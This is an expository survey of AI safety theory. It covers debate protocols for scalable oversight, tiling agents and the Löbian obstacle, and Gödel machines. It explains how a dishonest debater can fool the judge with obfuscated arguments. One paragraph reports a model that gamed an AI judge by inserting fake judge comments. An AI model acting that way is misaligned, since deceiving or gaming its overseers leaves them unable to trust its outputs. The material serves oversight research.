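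Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and the judge doesn't need to hear the rest because each debater has chosen the point most likely to win.

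Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### Debaters who know the whole tree

Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are really 172. The rules also require her to say how many there are below 512. If she gives the correct number, 97, she is claiming that the upper half contains 76 primes, when it really contains 75. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide it in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. The same method would settle the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in 1,000 rounds.

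However, Bob has to know the correct count for every interval Alice might name, so he must be able to do the whole enormous count himself. Irving and colleagues assume he can, because their theoretical debaters have unlimited computing power. The result that debate reaches PSPACE relies on this assumption.

In a debate about anything else, a debater with unlimited computing power in effect knows how the judge would rule on every possible debate, which amounts to a complete prediction of the judge. If a debater can choose among 1,000 statements at each of ten turns, there are 10³⁰ possible debates.

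In a small enough game, debaters can come close to this. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debaters saw the whole image and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and both planned their moves by running the judge on thousands of possible continuations. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels and 88.9 percent with debate, but only 74.4 percent with debate if the liar didn't have to name a false digit in advance. Making a debater commit early helps the honest side, and later protocols also do this.

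Irving and colleagues also point out the debaters need to be about equally strong, since Bob may be unable to refute the lies of a much stronger Alice. They suggest using the same network for both and letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns. This would make a deliberate lie easy to notice, though not necessarily to refute. Sharing these activations doesn't create a loop, because neither debater sees what the other is computing now.

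### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 after running debates between people about physics problems. The dishonest debater divides a false claim into subclaims, at least one of which must be false, but neither debater can feasibly find out which one.

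The standard example is about factoring. Let N be the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that N is not prime without finding either factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of N into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of these ten claims is false. But he can't tell which, because if he could do this in every round, he could factor N. He has to guess, and Alice then divides the interval he picks into ten smaller ones. Reaching a single number takes about 300 rounds, so if he guesses at random, his chance of ending up at the factor is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

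Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, and she doesn't need to predict which interval Bob will pick. She relies only on his being unable to do better than guess. The judge can't side with Bob just because he says that one of the claims must be false but he doesn't know which, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that was sound.

Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, because a person may divide a question into subquestions that the model can't answer.

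### Writing out the whole argument

One remedy, used in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to stop dividing claims and make Alice write out every step of her argument at the start. Bob reads the whole text and points to one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of work to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. For example, if Alice drafts a contract of 10,000 sentences and justifies each of them, the judge might have to read only one sentence and its justification.

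Bob no longer has to factor N. To defend the claim that N is prime, Alice would have to write out either about 10³⁰⁰ trial divisions, which is impossible, or a shorter argument containing a mistake that Bob can find by reading it.

Each debater has to model the judge, but not the other debater. The theory gives both debaters unrestricted access to human judgement, which in practice means that they predict what a person would say about any step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that AI systems may not be able to make very accurate predictions on every question. The predictions matter even more after training, when no human takes part and the user trusts one debater's output unless the other objects.

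In another version of the protocol, the predictions are probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because she expects 75 percent of human raters to find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, the developers ask the raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75 percent. The number of ratings does not grow with the length of the argument, but it does grow with K², where K measures how much a small change in the raters' probabilities can change the final conclusion. The published protocol takes 192 × (150K)² × log 100 ratings, or about 20 million when K is 1, though a more careful analysis could probably reduce this figure a great deal.

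The greater difficulty is writing the argument out in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could judge is far too long for the system to produce. Similarly, a programmer would never finish if they had to document every line so thoroughly that no reviewer could raise an unanswered question. This is the reason to return to dividing claims, if obfuscation can be dealt with.

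### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol that tries to do this by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one and only says how probable each of them is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, which works as follows:

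1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice receives a small reward, which is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer is likely to be right.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high. She then divides the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
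4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters return to step 2. After d rounds of this, a human judgement on a small piece of evidence takes the place of Bob's estimates.

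Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose he gives a program a 90 percent chance of working. Alice says this is too high and divides the program into two parts that both have to work. If Bob gives each part an independent 80 percent chance, his new estimates imply only a 64 percent chance for the whole program. Alice then gains 0.26 on average, multiplied by a weight for the round. Bob can avoid such losses only by staying consistent from round to round and agreeing with the human at the end.

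Suppose that Alice claims N is prime and divides the possible factors into ten intervals. Bob says that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. This fits his view that N is not prime, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She can continue with any interval and say that Bob's 90 percent probability that it contains no factor is too low. But if she has no idea where the factor is, she gains 0.1 the nine times out of ten she is right and loses 0.9 the one time she is wrong, so on average she gains nothing. Bob has answered the obfuscated argument without knowing any more about the factor than she does.

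A dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, all of them true. Bob says the claim is certainly false, then says exactly one subclaim is false, with a 10 percent chance of it being any given one. These estimates are consistent, but his error has shrunk from 100 percent on the claim to 10 percent on each subclaim. After another round it could be 1 percent, so an honest Alice would have very little error to point out.

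Stability rules out arguments of this kind. The division is ρ-stable if, whenever the true answers to the subclaims are changed at random so that each is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. In the example, each subclaim is wrong with probability 0.1 and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ must be at least 10. The protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ from each round to the next, which compensates for how fast Bob's error can shrink.

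The first version of the paper defined stability by changes in the conditional probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. This definition led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected the definition and joined the paper as co-authors. The new definition limits the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong, no matter how the errors are related.

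The honest prover must also be able to answer every subquestion that could come up. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds of division, there are 111,110 possible subquestions. She doesn't have to write all the answers down, but she looks for the subclaim on which Bob is most wrong, and she can't know in advance which one that will be. This is a strong requirement, since an experienced doctor may recognise a disease at once and still be unable to answer every question in a textbook argument for the diagnosis.

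These two conditions affect only the protocol's usefulness. If Alice has no stable division, or can't answer all her own subquestions, she may lose even though her claim is true, but a false claim doesn't become any easier to defend. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some true claims may lose because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that debaters could leave mathematical subclaims to a proof checker like Lean and debate the rest, since mathematical proofs usually depend on every step.

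### Why the estimator has to move second

Bob's estimates can be wrong, as long as Alice can't distinguish them from the truth well enough to benefit. How accurate they must be therefore depends on what Alice can work out. To show that such estimates exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob using Alice as a component.

The procedure starts with a Bob who considers all combinations of answers equally likely. If a test made from a few runs of Alice's own strategy can distinguish his estimates from the true answers on average, the procedure adjusts his estimates to do better on that test, then repeats with another. This provably stops after a limited number of adjustments. No test of this kind then works, so Alice has no way to find mistakes large enough to matter.

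The resulting Bob is a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations, that can also run Alice's strategy at any point. It has on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²

operations, where n is the length of the question in bits and η is the extra reward that a dishonest Alice might still obtain. Bob's model of his opponent is therefore Alice herself, as a black box that he consults many times.

For fixed q, this is efficient by the standards of complexity theory, but the numbers can be enormous. Each extra subclaim per round multiplies 2^(3q) by eight, so going from four subclaims to ten multiplies it by about 260,000. The permitted η is also small. If ρ is 4 and there are five rounds of division, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. For the theorem to guarantee that Alice is right more than 95 percent of the time, η must be about a hundredth of that reward,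 which makes 1/η² about 170 billion.

Nobody can carry out the construction either, since each adjustment compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training has to produce one.

The construction works only if Alice's strategy is fixed first. She can still respond to the probabilities that Bob announces during the debate, but her rule for responding can't depend on how he arrives at them. The calculation ends because Bob contains copies of Alice but she contains no copy of him. If each could run the other, neither program would finish. A fixed limit on running time wouldn't help, because each would need more computing power than the other.

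Game theorists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response. The leader may consider how the follower would respond to each possible strategy. This isn't circular, because the follower responds to a strategy that is already settled.

Alice hears Bob's estimates before she acts, which is one of the conditions for a contrary program. But Bob estimates whether subclaims are true, and Alice can't change whether they are by reacting to him. She can only choose which subclaim to discuss next, and the tests used to build Bob already allow for choices that depend on his estimates. In the last round, Alice must also give her evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adapt the evidence to the path the debate has taken.

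Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he is always close to the best response to her current strategy. The guarantee would no longer apply if developers trained Alice further without updating Bob.

### Honest play that doesn't depend on the opponent

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes the need to model the opponent. Alice divides a claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses at once, or picks one subclaim at random for the next round. The human judge checks the final claim.

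Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on some question support a certain assumption, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 examples must be false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, just over a quarter, of finding a false one. Ten independent picks would find at least one about 95 percent of the time. But if Alice lists only 50 papers, her conclusion could be wrong with just one false example among them, and Bob may have to check all 50 to find it.

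| Papers Alice lists, out of 99 | Fewest false examples if there is no majority | Chance that one check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, which is the ρ in the corrected definition of stability. For other kinds of argument, its definition uses sensitive blocks. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of Alice's answers in the set would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is the fractional block sensitivity. In the second row, every set of 17 listed papers is a sensitive block, so Bob gives each listed paper a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17 ≈ 3.9.

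If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers must form a sensitive block. Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, so his chance of picking a false answer is at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, he reaches a false claim that the judge can check with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that minimum is 1 in 64, and 191 repetitions are enough to catch Alice with at least 95 percent probability. If each claim has 99 subclaims, a full search would have to examine about 970,000 claims.

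Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are false or how she chose them. If she divides the possible factors of N into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor, the sensitivity is 10. If the limit is 4, this exceeds it, and Bob wins without looking for a factor.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. An honest Alice always wins if she has a division within the limit and can answer all its subquestions. An honest Bob catches any false claim with overwhelming probability, given enough repetitions. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions.

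Alice can even know Bob's whole strategy, since she can calculate the same weights, but she must not be able to predict his random choice. If she could, she would tell the truth about the subclaim he was going to pick and lie about the others.

The number of repetitions is close to the best possible. Li and colleagues consider a checker that sees the whole tree of subclaims, has the help of an honest Bob and may ask for human judgements in any order. If every division in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different, a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − e needs at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d judgements. For ρ = 4, five rounds (d = 5) and 90 percent reliability, the minimum is 820. With fewer judgements, the checker will always be likely to miss some set of final judgements that would reverse the conclusion.

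These 820 judgements include any that Bob predicts instead of asking a person. Developers could leave the human only one question by having Alice write out the whole tree, as in doubly-efficient debate, but writing it would take on the order of q^d steps.

### Doing without the second debater

Bob now has so little to do that the judge could have an ordinary computer calculate the weights and make the random choice. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves more generally that if an honest opponent can work efficiently, a single prover can replace the debate with the same guarantees.

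Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and that developers may not be able to count on either condition. Their protocols use only one prover and a judge who makes spot checks. These work if the conclusion stays the same when up to a small share ε of the human judgements are wrong, and the most efficient protocol needs a number of checks proportional to 1/ε. Developers could make a conclusion more robust to such errors by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

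Earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite shows that a single prover can't do this for every problem. If a conclusion depends on every one of a million human judgements, the judge has to check them all. A second debater can help by pointing to the wrong one, but only if that debater can find it.

### The judge as a black box

Nearly all of this theory treats the judge as a black box, which is why debate needed its own theory. In classical results on interactive proofs, a single powerful prover can convince a weak checker of any true answer to a PSPACE problem, but the proofs use the code of the computation being checked, and nobody has such code for human judgement. Li and colleagues' lower bound also assumes a black-box judge, so a protocol that used some of the judge's inner workings might do better.

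Debate protocols that treat the judge as a black box still assume that the judge is right about the small claims at the end of a debate, or at least that the judge's answers are the standard we want. They also assume that these answers don't depend on the path the debate took. Human judges may not meet these assumptions. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is already familiar. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects.

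Random mistakes are easier to handle than systematic ones, because stable arguments can survive some random mistakes, while systematic mistakes can affect every check in the same direction. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input as a separate assumption from stability. Irving points out that systematic bias can make the human reasoning behind a debate unsafe before training begins. His example is AI systems that do safety research, where the people judging the work would like to believe that a new safety scheme will succeed.

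Debaters may also know things that they can't demonstrate to the judge through any chain of reasoning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that AI systems' advantage over people is likely to come more from having learned facts about the world that people haven't than from computing more. A debater can't prove such a fact by breaking it into steps if the judge can't check the last step.

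Experiments suggest that the judge's behaviour matters at least as much as the debaters' skill in answering each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested language models on programming and logic problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. It didn't help for two pairs of models, in which the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique provided most of the benefit. At least on these tasks, the debaters had little need to think several moves ahead.

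An opponent can also make it harder to fool the judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), models learned from the verdicts of an AI judge. Without an opponent, the model learned tricks such as inserting fake comments from the judge, and its accuracy eventually declined. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak, which was about 2 percentage points higher. This closed roughly 45 percent of the gap to a model trained on verified answers.

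### How much of the judge's time a debate needs

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, a judge only has to read a small number of bits of the debate and its question. This number is proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. For a question of a million bits, they estimate about 20.

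Alice again writes everything out. Suppose the judge's procedure for deciding the debate is a circuit with a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to get the number of that gate, then three more for its output and two inputs, which makes 23. No method can do much better if the answer may depend on any bit of the question, because a judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one based on those before, has only about a million possible places to look.

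This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and know the judge's circuit, so Alice can write down every step of the judge's reasoning in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited computing power or the judge is opaque. A human judge is opaque, and answering a question is usually much harder for a person than reading one bit. The theorem is therefore good evidence that a debate can be long without taking much of the judge's time, but it doesn't show how many hours a real judge would need.

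## Agents that must prove their successors safe

An agent that can rewrite its own code has to judge reasoning it hasn't done yet, because the new version will make choices the current one never considered. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how such an agent could approve a better version of itself and be sure its goal would survive the change. They called this the problem of tiling, because each agent approves a successor much like itself and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. More generally, a property tiles if an agent that has it does not prefer to remove it from its successors.

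Yudkowsky's post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announces work on an agent that takes an action only when it has a proof, from fixed axioms, that the action meets its goal. He explains that testing each new version would not be enough, because if every rewrite carries its own small risk of corrupting the goal, the risks accumulate. With a 0.1 percent risk each time, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 rewrites is about 63 percent. Proofs don't add a new risk at each step, because if the axioms are true, so is everything that follows from them. Yudkowsky accepts that formal logic describes most of the world badly, but it describes a computer chip well, and an agent would first rewrite itself on a chip.

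*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a version of this agent with three parts. A fallback policy supplies a default action, such as doing nothing. A suggester proposes another action, with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid.

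Nobody has to trust the suggester, because a valid proof stays valid whatever the suggester leaves out. If the agent acted on probabilities, it would have to trust the suggester not to withhold information. Suppose a bet pays $50 if a coin landed heads and $10 if it landed tails, and the agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average. At even odds the bet is worth $30, so the agent accepts it. A suggester that had seen the coin land tails could therefore get the agent to accept a bet worth only $10 by not mentioning the result.

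### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the agent runs a city's waterworks, and its goal is to keep the water drinkable. It wants to hand over to a successor that has a faster planner but uses the same theory T and also acts only on proofs. Let Safe(b) mean that action b keeps the water drinkable, and let □Safe(b) mean, as before, that T proves Safe(b). The agent has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe, and the natural argument goes like this:

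1. The successor's code allows an action b only after the successor has found a proof of Safe(b). The agent can read this code, so T proves that, for every b, if the successor takes b, then □Safe(b).
2. The agent needs a stronger conclusion, which is that for every b, if the successor takes b, then Safe(b).
3. To get from line 1 to line 2, the agent needs T to prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every b.
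4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only if T already proves Safe(b).
5. T would therefore have to prove that every possible action is safe, including pumping raw sewage into the mains. If T can also prove that pumping sewage is unsafe, T is inconsistent.

This is the Löbian obstacle. We find the argument convincing because we believe T's theorems are true, but the agent can't complete it using only T. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, that would require proving in T that no action is worse than the new default.

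The agent can't avoid this problem by ruling out harmful actions one at a time. To rule out pumping sewage, it would have to show that the successor will never find a proof that pumping sewage is safe. T already proves that pumping sewage is unsafe, so showing that no proof of its safety exists would prove that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

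### Why simulating the successor doesn't help

The agent could instead run the successor's code and look at what it does. This might work for a simple controller with few inputs, but a waterworks with dozens of sensors has far too many combinations of readings to try. The successor may also have a faster computer, and it will build successors of its own. An agent that finished the simulation would already have done all of the successor's thinking, so it would gain little by building the successor.

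The Vingean principle rejects complete self-prediction and instead bases trust in a successor on the successor's general properties. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

*Vingean reflection* explains that in formal work this principle becomes a rule that the agent may reason about all of its successor's actions together but not about any particular one. The argument about the waterworks follows this rule, since each line is about every action b. So Löb's theorem stops the agent even though it is already reasoning in the right way.

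### The cost of too much trust

Designers could add the missing step as an axiom by writing down a theory whose axioms include the claim that whatever the theory proves is true. But by Löb's theorem this theory is inconsistent, so an agent using it could prove that any action was safe.

Fallenstein and Soares use an example they call the procrastination paradox to show what might go wrong. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that if it does nothing, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Since it trusts its later self's proofs, it concludes that waiting is fine. Its later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

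With ordinary axioms, the agent can't prove that its later self will press the button, so it presses the button now. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents procrastination, and a good remedy has to remove the obstacle without letting the agent procrastinate.

The paradox is also the best evidence that the problem isn't limited to formal proofs. The agent's reasoning depends only on having enough trust in its later self, and Fallenstein found nearly the same paradox in a system that Christiano and others had designed to use probabilities instead of proofs. One commenter on Yudkowsky's announcement doubted the work would be useful, because an AI could be designed in so many ways that any one model is unlikely to be relevant. Yudkowsky replied that a formal model is worth having even if it's wrong, because researchers can then state exactly what it fails to do. This is a good reason to study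 the model, but it doesn't show that real systems will run into the obstacle.

### Chains of theories

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆. But after seven rewrites the agent is left with T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. Starting with an infinite index doesn't help. The indices would then be ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite, and every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

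Each successor can also prove less than the one before. In one mathematical game, a player cuts heads off a hydra, which grows new ones. If we build the chain on Peano arithmetic instead of set theory, the bottom theory can prove that the player beats a hydra of any given height, but unlike the next theory up, it can't prove that the player beats every hydra.

Another approach is to make the indices rise, so that T₀ includes axioms stating that T₁'s theorems are true, T₁ includes the same axioms about T₂, and so on forever. The obvious version is inconsistent, because raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, so T₀ can prove that its own theorems are true.

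Yudkowsky and Herreshoff prevented this by adding a condition to the axioms. In the theory with index n, the axioms about the next theory apply only if n does not encode a proof that set theory is contradictory. T₀ can verify the condition for each n separately but can't prove it for all n at once, so it can't raise all the indices together. However, T₀ can prove that the condition fails for some n, so an agent using T₀ would believe that set theory is contradictory.

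Fallenstein later found an infinite rising sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each can prove that the next is right about one class of claims, those stating that some checkable fact holds at every time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t". Fallenstein and Soares explain that an agent can put its comparisons of expected utility into this form if it discounts future rewards, because rewards after a late enough time can then change the total by only a tiny, known amount. Such an agent can keep approving rewrites indefinitely. This seems the most promising remedy of the group, though they still described a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

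### Parametric polymorphism

Parametric polymorphism, which came from Fallenstein, uses one theory for every generation. The theory contains a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, but no axiom fixes which number it is. An agent may take an action only if it proves that nothing bad will happen for κ steps. In place of the forbidden rule of self-trust, the theory has a weaker one:

If κ > 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

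Suppose a successor will act one step from now, after proving that its action is safe for κ steps. The weaker rule lets its parent conclude only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. But the parent also counts the step before the successor acts, for a total of κ, so it can approve the successor. If κ is 0, there is no later step to consider. The successor can approve its own successor with the same argument, so the horizon never shrinks.

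The theory is consistent with κ being any whole number, however large. We can therefore conclude from outside that the agents are safe for any number of steps, although none of them can prove this about itself. A guarantee over a finite horizon of unknown length replaces complete prediction. It is hard to say what value an agent that really believed this theory would assign to κ. The method also suits goals of avoiding harm better than goals of eventually achieving something, which have no natural horizon.

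Researchers have found it difficult to turn such ideas into software. Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist, worked with a team on an agent based on a related scheme called model polymorphism. According to the Future of Life Institute (2019), the team built much of the necessary infrastructure and learned more about what a prototype would require.

### When Löb's theorem helps

Real agents can search only for proofs up to some length, so Löb's theorem, which allows proofs of any length, might seem irrelevant to them. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version with a length limit. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough as k increases. For practical proof systems, Critch expects that anything growing faster than the logarithm of k will do. The theorem is then:

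Suppose T proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of length at most f(k), then p(k) is true. Then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

An agent therefore can't avoid the obstacle in general by trusting only short proofs. But the same theorem can help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Critch considers players that are programs and can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, looks for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

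When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. We might expect both searches to fail instead, since each program seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none got it right at first. To see why the programs cooperate, let p(k) be the statement that they do. If there is a proof of p(k) within the limit, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. T can prove this implication for every k, so by Critch's theorem it also proves p(k) for every large k, and the programs find such a proof.

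FairBot only needs a proof that its opponent will cooperate, not a complete prediction of what the opponent will do. If it can't find a proof, it defects, so a defector can't exploit it. It can cooperate with programs whose code differs from its own, as long as they also cooperate whenever they find a proof that their opponent will. These predictions don't lead to a contradiction because a program that is predicted to cooperate does so, rather than doing the opposite.

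Similar reasoning can help an agent trust its successors, but whether it works depends on details that shouldn't matter. In one example, an endless line of agents can each continue for a small gain, quit for nothing or explode for a loss of 10. Each agent searches for proofs in a fixed order and takes the first action that provably reaches some target payoff. If they all begin by checking whether continuing reaches a suitable target, Löb's theorem yields a proof that they all continue. But if the next agent begins by checking whether exploding is worth more than −10, the current agent may quit because it can't prove that this check will fail, even though the check can succeed only if arithmetic is inconsistent.

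### Payor's chocolate example

A forum post from 2017, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, reduces the whole problem to two questions. A program X has to say whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses it, and so on. X is a winner if it never loses. All the programs below say yes to chocolate, but they have different rules for accepting Y:

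| Rule | When X accepts Y | Does X accept itself? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successors | Never | No | X can never improve |
| Exact copies | Y has the same code as X | Yes | X rejects a copy with one extra comment |
| Proven winners | T proves that Y is a winner | No | X meets the Löbian obstacle |
| Conditional | T proves that if X is a winner, so is Y | Yes | X also accepts every loser |
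| No faster loss | T proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | Yes | X is a winner only if T's theorems are true |

The conditional rule fails because of Löb's theorem. Suppose Y refuses chocolate, and let A be the statement that X accepts Y. A winner accepts only winners, so A implies that if X is a winner, Y is too. If T proves A, it therefore also proves that if X is a winner, Y is too, and the rule then makes X accept Y. This argument is a proof in T of □A → A, the statement that A is true if T proves it. By Löb's theorem, T then proves A, so X accepts a successor that refuses chocolate.

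In *Working through a small tiling result*, from May 2025, Payor goes back to the rule of accepting proven winners and changes what X has to prove. At first, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. X accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. To accept itself, X would have to prove:

For every Y, if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good.

If Y refuses chocolate, it isn't good, so this claim implies that T never proves that Y is good. T would then have proved its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent.

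Payor then redefines "good". A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is good in this new sense. The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about what T proves, which the diagonal lemma allows. To accept itself, X now has to prove:

For every Y, if T proves that Y is good, then T proves that Y is good.

X only has to show that whenever it accepts a successor, there will be a proof that this successor is good. This is trivially true, so X accepts itself. It no longer has to show in advance that all future proofs will be correct. The new program also accepts the old one and every successor the old one would have accepted.

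A commenter worried that several properties might fit the new definition, in which case programs using different ones would reject each other. The commenter withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all such properties are provably equivalent.

The example still assumes that T's theorems are true. X proves that its successors will come with proofs, but only someone who trusts T can conclude that they will take the chocolate. If T were inconsistent, it would prove that every program was good, and X would accept a successor that refused the chocolate. We have to make the same assumption about any agent that acts on proofs. With Payor's change, the designers still have to make it, but the agent no longer needs it in its own reasoning.

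The method is also fragile, as Payor acknowledges. For example, X rejects a program that accepts Y when T proves that there is a proof that Y is good. X does so because it would first have to show that whenever T proves such a proof exists, one does exist. A person who trusts T would readily accept the program.

The type of goal matters too. Every program in the chain has to take the chocolate itself, so none can leave the job to a successor. But suppose the goal is instead for some program to press a button eventually, and we call a program good if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that T proves is good. A program that never presses the button and always hands over to an exact copy is then good if T proves that it is good. By Löb's theorem, T does prove it, so the procrastination paradox returns under the new definition.

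Another commenter suggested accepting a small chance of failure in each generation, provided the chances shrink fast enough. If the first successor has a 0.5 percent chance of failing and the chance halves with each generation after that, the total risk stays below 1 percent forever. Payor replied that we would then need a reason to trust the probabilities. As Demski and colleagues note, the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. The next section covers what such agents need instead.

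### Gödel machines

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), published a decade before the work on tiling, describes an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known about the environment, and the utility it should maximise. The machine switches to a new program when it finds a proof that switching now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. The new program may replace any part of the machine's code, including the proof search.

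Schmidhuber proves that every such switch is globally optimal, meaning that switching now is better than waiting for anything the search might find later. Suppose the machine has found a change that makes it 10 percent faster, but might find one within the hour that doubles its speed. The value of continuing to search already includes that possibility, so if the machine proves that switching now has a higher value, it has accounted for the larger speedup. It doesn't have to calculate either value exactly, only prove which is higher.

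The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a Gödel machine therefore can't approve another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. The first machine also has trouble proving that a change is better than staying as it is, because it can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might use the inconsistency to "prove" that some action was best, and that action might happen to be the best one.

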